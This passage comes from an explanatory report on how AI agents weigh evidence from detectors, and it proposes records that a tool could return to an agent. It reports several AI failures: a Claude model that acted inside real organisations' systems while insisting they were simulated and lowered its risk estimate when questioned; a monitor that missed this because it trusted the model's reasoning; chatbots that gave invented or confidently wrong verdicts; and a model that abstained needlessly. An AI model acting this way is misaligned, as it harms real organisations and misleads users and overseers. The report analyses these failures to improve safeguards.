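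Putting one language model in charge improved accuracy by 13 points over simple fusion. Separate auditors added 2 points and the warnings added 2.5. Each of these two gains amounts to only a few images and could be due to chance. Li and colleagues credit the auditors with a larger gain, but the versions they compare also differ in the warnings. Replacing Google's open Gemma model with GPT-5 as judge added another 13 points, almost entirely by reducing false alarms.

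Simple fusion is a weak baseline, because a false alarm from any one of the seven detectors is enough to flag an image. The comparison left out logistic fusion, described earlier, which learns how much weight to give each detector. GPT-5 was also given the image itself, so some of its advantage may come from recognising authentic photographs rather than from weighing detectors.

Even a flag from the best version is modest evidence. If 10% of images are manipulated, a flagged image has only a 35% chance of being manipulated. The judge also sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. For 14 of the 86 manipulated images that GPT-5 flagged, it credited a detector that wasn't designed for that kind of manipulation.

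### When an agent should abstain

In *Don't Guess, Escalate*, Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) propose that forensic agents abstain when detectors disagree or the evidence is weak, and let people investigate further. They also want agents to allow for correlation between detectors and to log the tools, versions and settings they used. The paper argues for this approach but doesn't test such an agent.

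Abstaining is often sensible. When detectors A and B disagreed in Ali's test, for example, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 1.1, which barely favours one answer over the other. But disagreement alone is a poor reason to abstain. Zhang collected 300 traffic records on which the uncorrupted detectors disagreed. One language model abstained on 63% of them, though the reliability-weighted formula classified at least 99% of them correctly. In a busy security centre, such a model would send about 2,400 easily resolved records a day to people.

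Agreement between detectors isn't a safe reason to decide either, because they can fail on the same content. An agent should follow the earlier rule for declining to judge, using penalties that somebody has set for each use.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Google's chatbot Gemini can call a detector for SynthID watermarks when a user asks whether AI made an image or video. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a fault in how Gemini reported the results. When Schenk uploaded an AI-generated file and a real one to the same chat, in different orders, and asked about each, Gemini always repeated its answer about the first file for the second.

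In such a chat, the second answer had a likelihood ratio of 1, no matter how accurate the watermark detector was. Google fixed the fault in July 2026. Some months earlier, The Intercept (2026) had received contradictory answers from Gemini about the same White House image. The first answer was that the image carried signs of Google's AI, and a later one was that Google's AI had not made it.

The detector can also be wrong or hard to interpret. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that the pictures were untouched, and the label doesn't distinguish between making a picture with AI and editing one, which are very different accusations.

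A chatbot can add false details to a correct result. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) gave Gemini an AI-generated picture of two politicians on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the picture as generated or edited with AI, but also dated the original photograph, without the mascot, to March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph. A user who trusted the watermark result might well believe the invented history too.

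Google's separate checking site uses more careful wording for a negative result. For an image made with Grok, which doesn't use SynthID, it displayed, "It is unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner." It also said that the image might have come from another company's generator, or from a partner's generator before that partner adopted the watermark. This wording identifies the hypothesis that the site tested, which is far better than "not AI". But "unlikely" describes a posterior probability, which depends on the base rate and on how heavily someone has edited the file, and the site has no information about either.

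When a picture has no mark they can read, chatbots mostly rely on how it looks and what they find online. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 false videos with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible logo and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The failures include refusals to answer, but many replies were confident and wrong. The chatbots disclosed in at most 13% of tests that they couldn't reliably detect AI content.

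The test included no genuine videos, so it can't give a full likelihood ratio. If Grok never called a genuine video AI-generated, its failure to flag a video would have a ratio of 0.95, which is almost no evidence that the video is authentic. Gemini identified every video when the logo was still visible, but Grok missed 30% of them and once attributed a clip to a nonexistent "Sora News".

Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about circulating claims and recorded 39 major errors. In most of the errors about AI images, the model called a fake real, but one Gemini model also called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Full Fact didn't report an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through developer channels that most people don't use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out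 of date.

Several chatbots gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its articles, and sometimes cited them. A reader who finds a fact-check and then asks a chatbot that draws on it has therefore consulted only one source.

### Discounting evidence of a real system

An agent can also be wrong about the origin of everything it sees. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had given them access.

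The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation while evidence accumulated that they were real. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident to fresh copies of the same model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of them.

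The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original model also had good reason to start with a high prior for a simulation, since its prompt described one. But it often treated realistic details as proof of an elaborate simulation, and a high prior doesn't change which hypothesis a piece of evidence favours. The model could reasonably have thought "this looks real, but a simulation is still more probable" and become less sure it was in a simulation with each new realistic detail.

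Even a small chance that the system was real should have mattered. If harming a real organisation is 50 times as bad as needlessly stopping an exercise, the model should stop whenever the chance that the system is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to "1 to 2% or less" without any new evidence. Across similar tests, it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of cases.

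More evidence often changed what the model wrote but not what it did. At one point in the incident, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replies mentioning that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful step about as often as before. It stopped taking that step only when told unambiguously that the system was real. Better calibration alone might therefore not have prevented the harm.

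In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly by the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote, and attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. One of its own monitoring systems would not have flagged the incident involving Mythos 5, because it too relied on the model's reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of the evidence isn't an independent check on that account.

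### What a tool should report to an agent

If a detector returns only a score, the agent has to guess how far to trust it. The detector could instead return a short record with everything the agent needs to use the result. The example below uses detector B's figures from Ali's test of images made with GPT-Image-2.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| File checked | A hash that identifies this file |
| Hypotheses compared | GPT-Image-2 made the image, or a person made it without AI |
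| Result in words | Flag: supports GPT-Image-2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 14 (plausible range 12 to 17); a missing flag would have 0.22 |
| Test population | 2,000 AI images posted on X and 2,000 Flickr photographs |
| Dates | AI images from 2026, photographs from 2004 to early 2014, plus the detector's version and test date |
| Dependence on other tools | Uses the same underlying image model as detector A; after a flag from A, the ratio is 8 |

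The hash would have shown that Gemini had mixed up files. The record includes the result in words because models can misread numbers. In an earlier version of Zhang's system, a language model adopted the false label in 307 cases where the independent check supported the true one, and most of its explanations cited the check as support for the false label. The record gives no posterior probability because calculating one requires the base rate, which the detector doesn't have. Chu and Huang found that giving models exact posteriors corrected some mistakes but caused new ones.

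Suppose a platform's agent receives a reported photograph from a group in which 8% of images come from GPT-Image-2 and the rest are human-made. The platform removes a post only above 80% and labels it above 50%. Before calling any tool, the agent records these figures and the question it has to answer. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It calls detectors A and B, and both flag the photograph. The agent checks that the records belong to this file and that the test images resemble it. If the picture were a poster that a person might have designed, the Flickr photographs would be a poor comparison and the agent should treat the ratio as unknown.
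2. An ordinary program, not the language model, combines the results. The measured ratio for flags from both detectors is 42, which gives a probability of 79%. Multiplying their separate ratios would have given 73 and a probability of 86%, and the agent would have removed the post.
3. The agent considers a SynthID check. If the photograph appeared on 27 April 2026, when most of the tested images had a mark, a missing mark would lower the probability to about 56%. A detected mark would raise it to about 98%, even if 5% of genuine photographs carried one from a small AI edit. The check could change the decision, so it is worth running. If the photograph appeared on 23 April, before OpenAI's images had marks, a missing mark would change nothing and the agent should skip the check.
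4. If the probability stays at 79%, the agent labels the post "possibly AI-generated" and sends it to a reviewer. It attaches the records themselves, because a model's summary can lose judgements about the evidence, as in LaunderBench.

The third step matters because agents often run checks that can't help them. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best choice was to test neither partner first, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all models, more than half of the unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the later decisions.

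Nobody has tested an agent with records like these. Yang and colleagues tested a much simpler version, in which they labelled search results as having high or low reliability. Every model they tested adopted fewer false results when those results were labelled "low", but the label only partly solved the problem. Instructions to verify a tool's output worked with all three kinds of tool and hardly reduced accuracy when the output was correct. A platform could combine both approaches, but it should keep the removal threshold in ordinary code so that the language model's arguments can't lower it.
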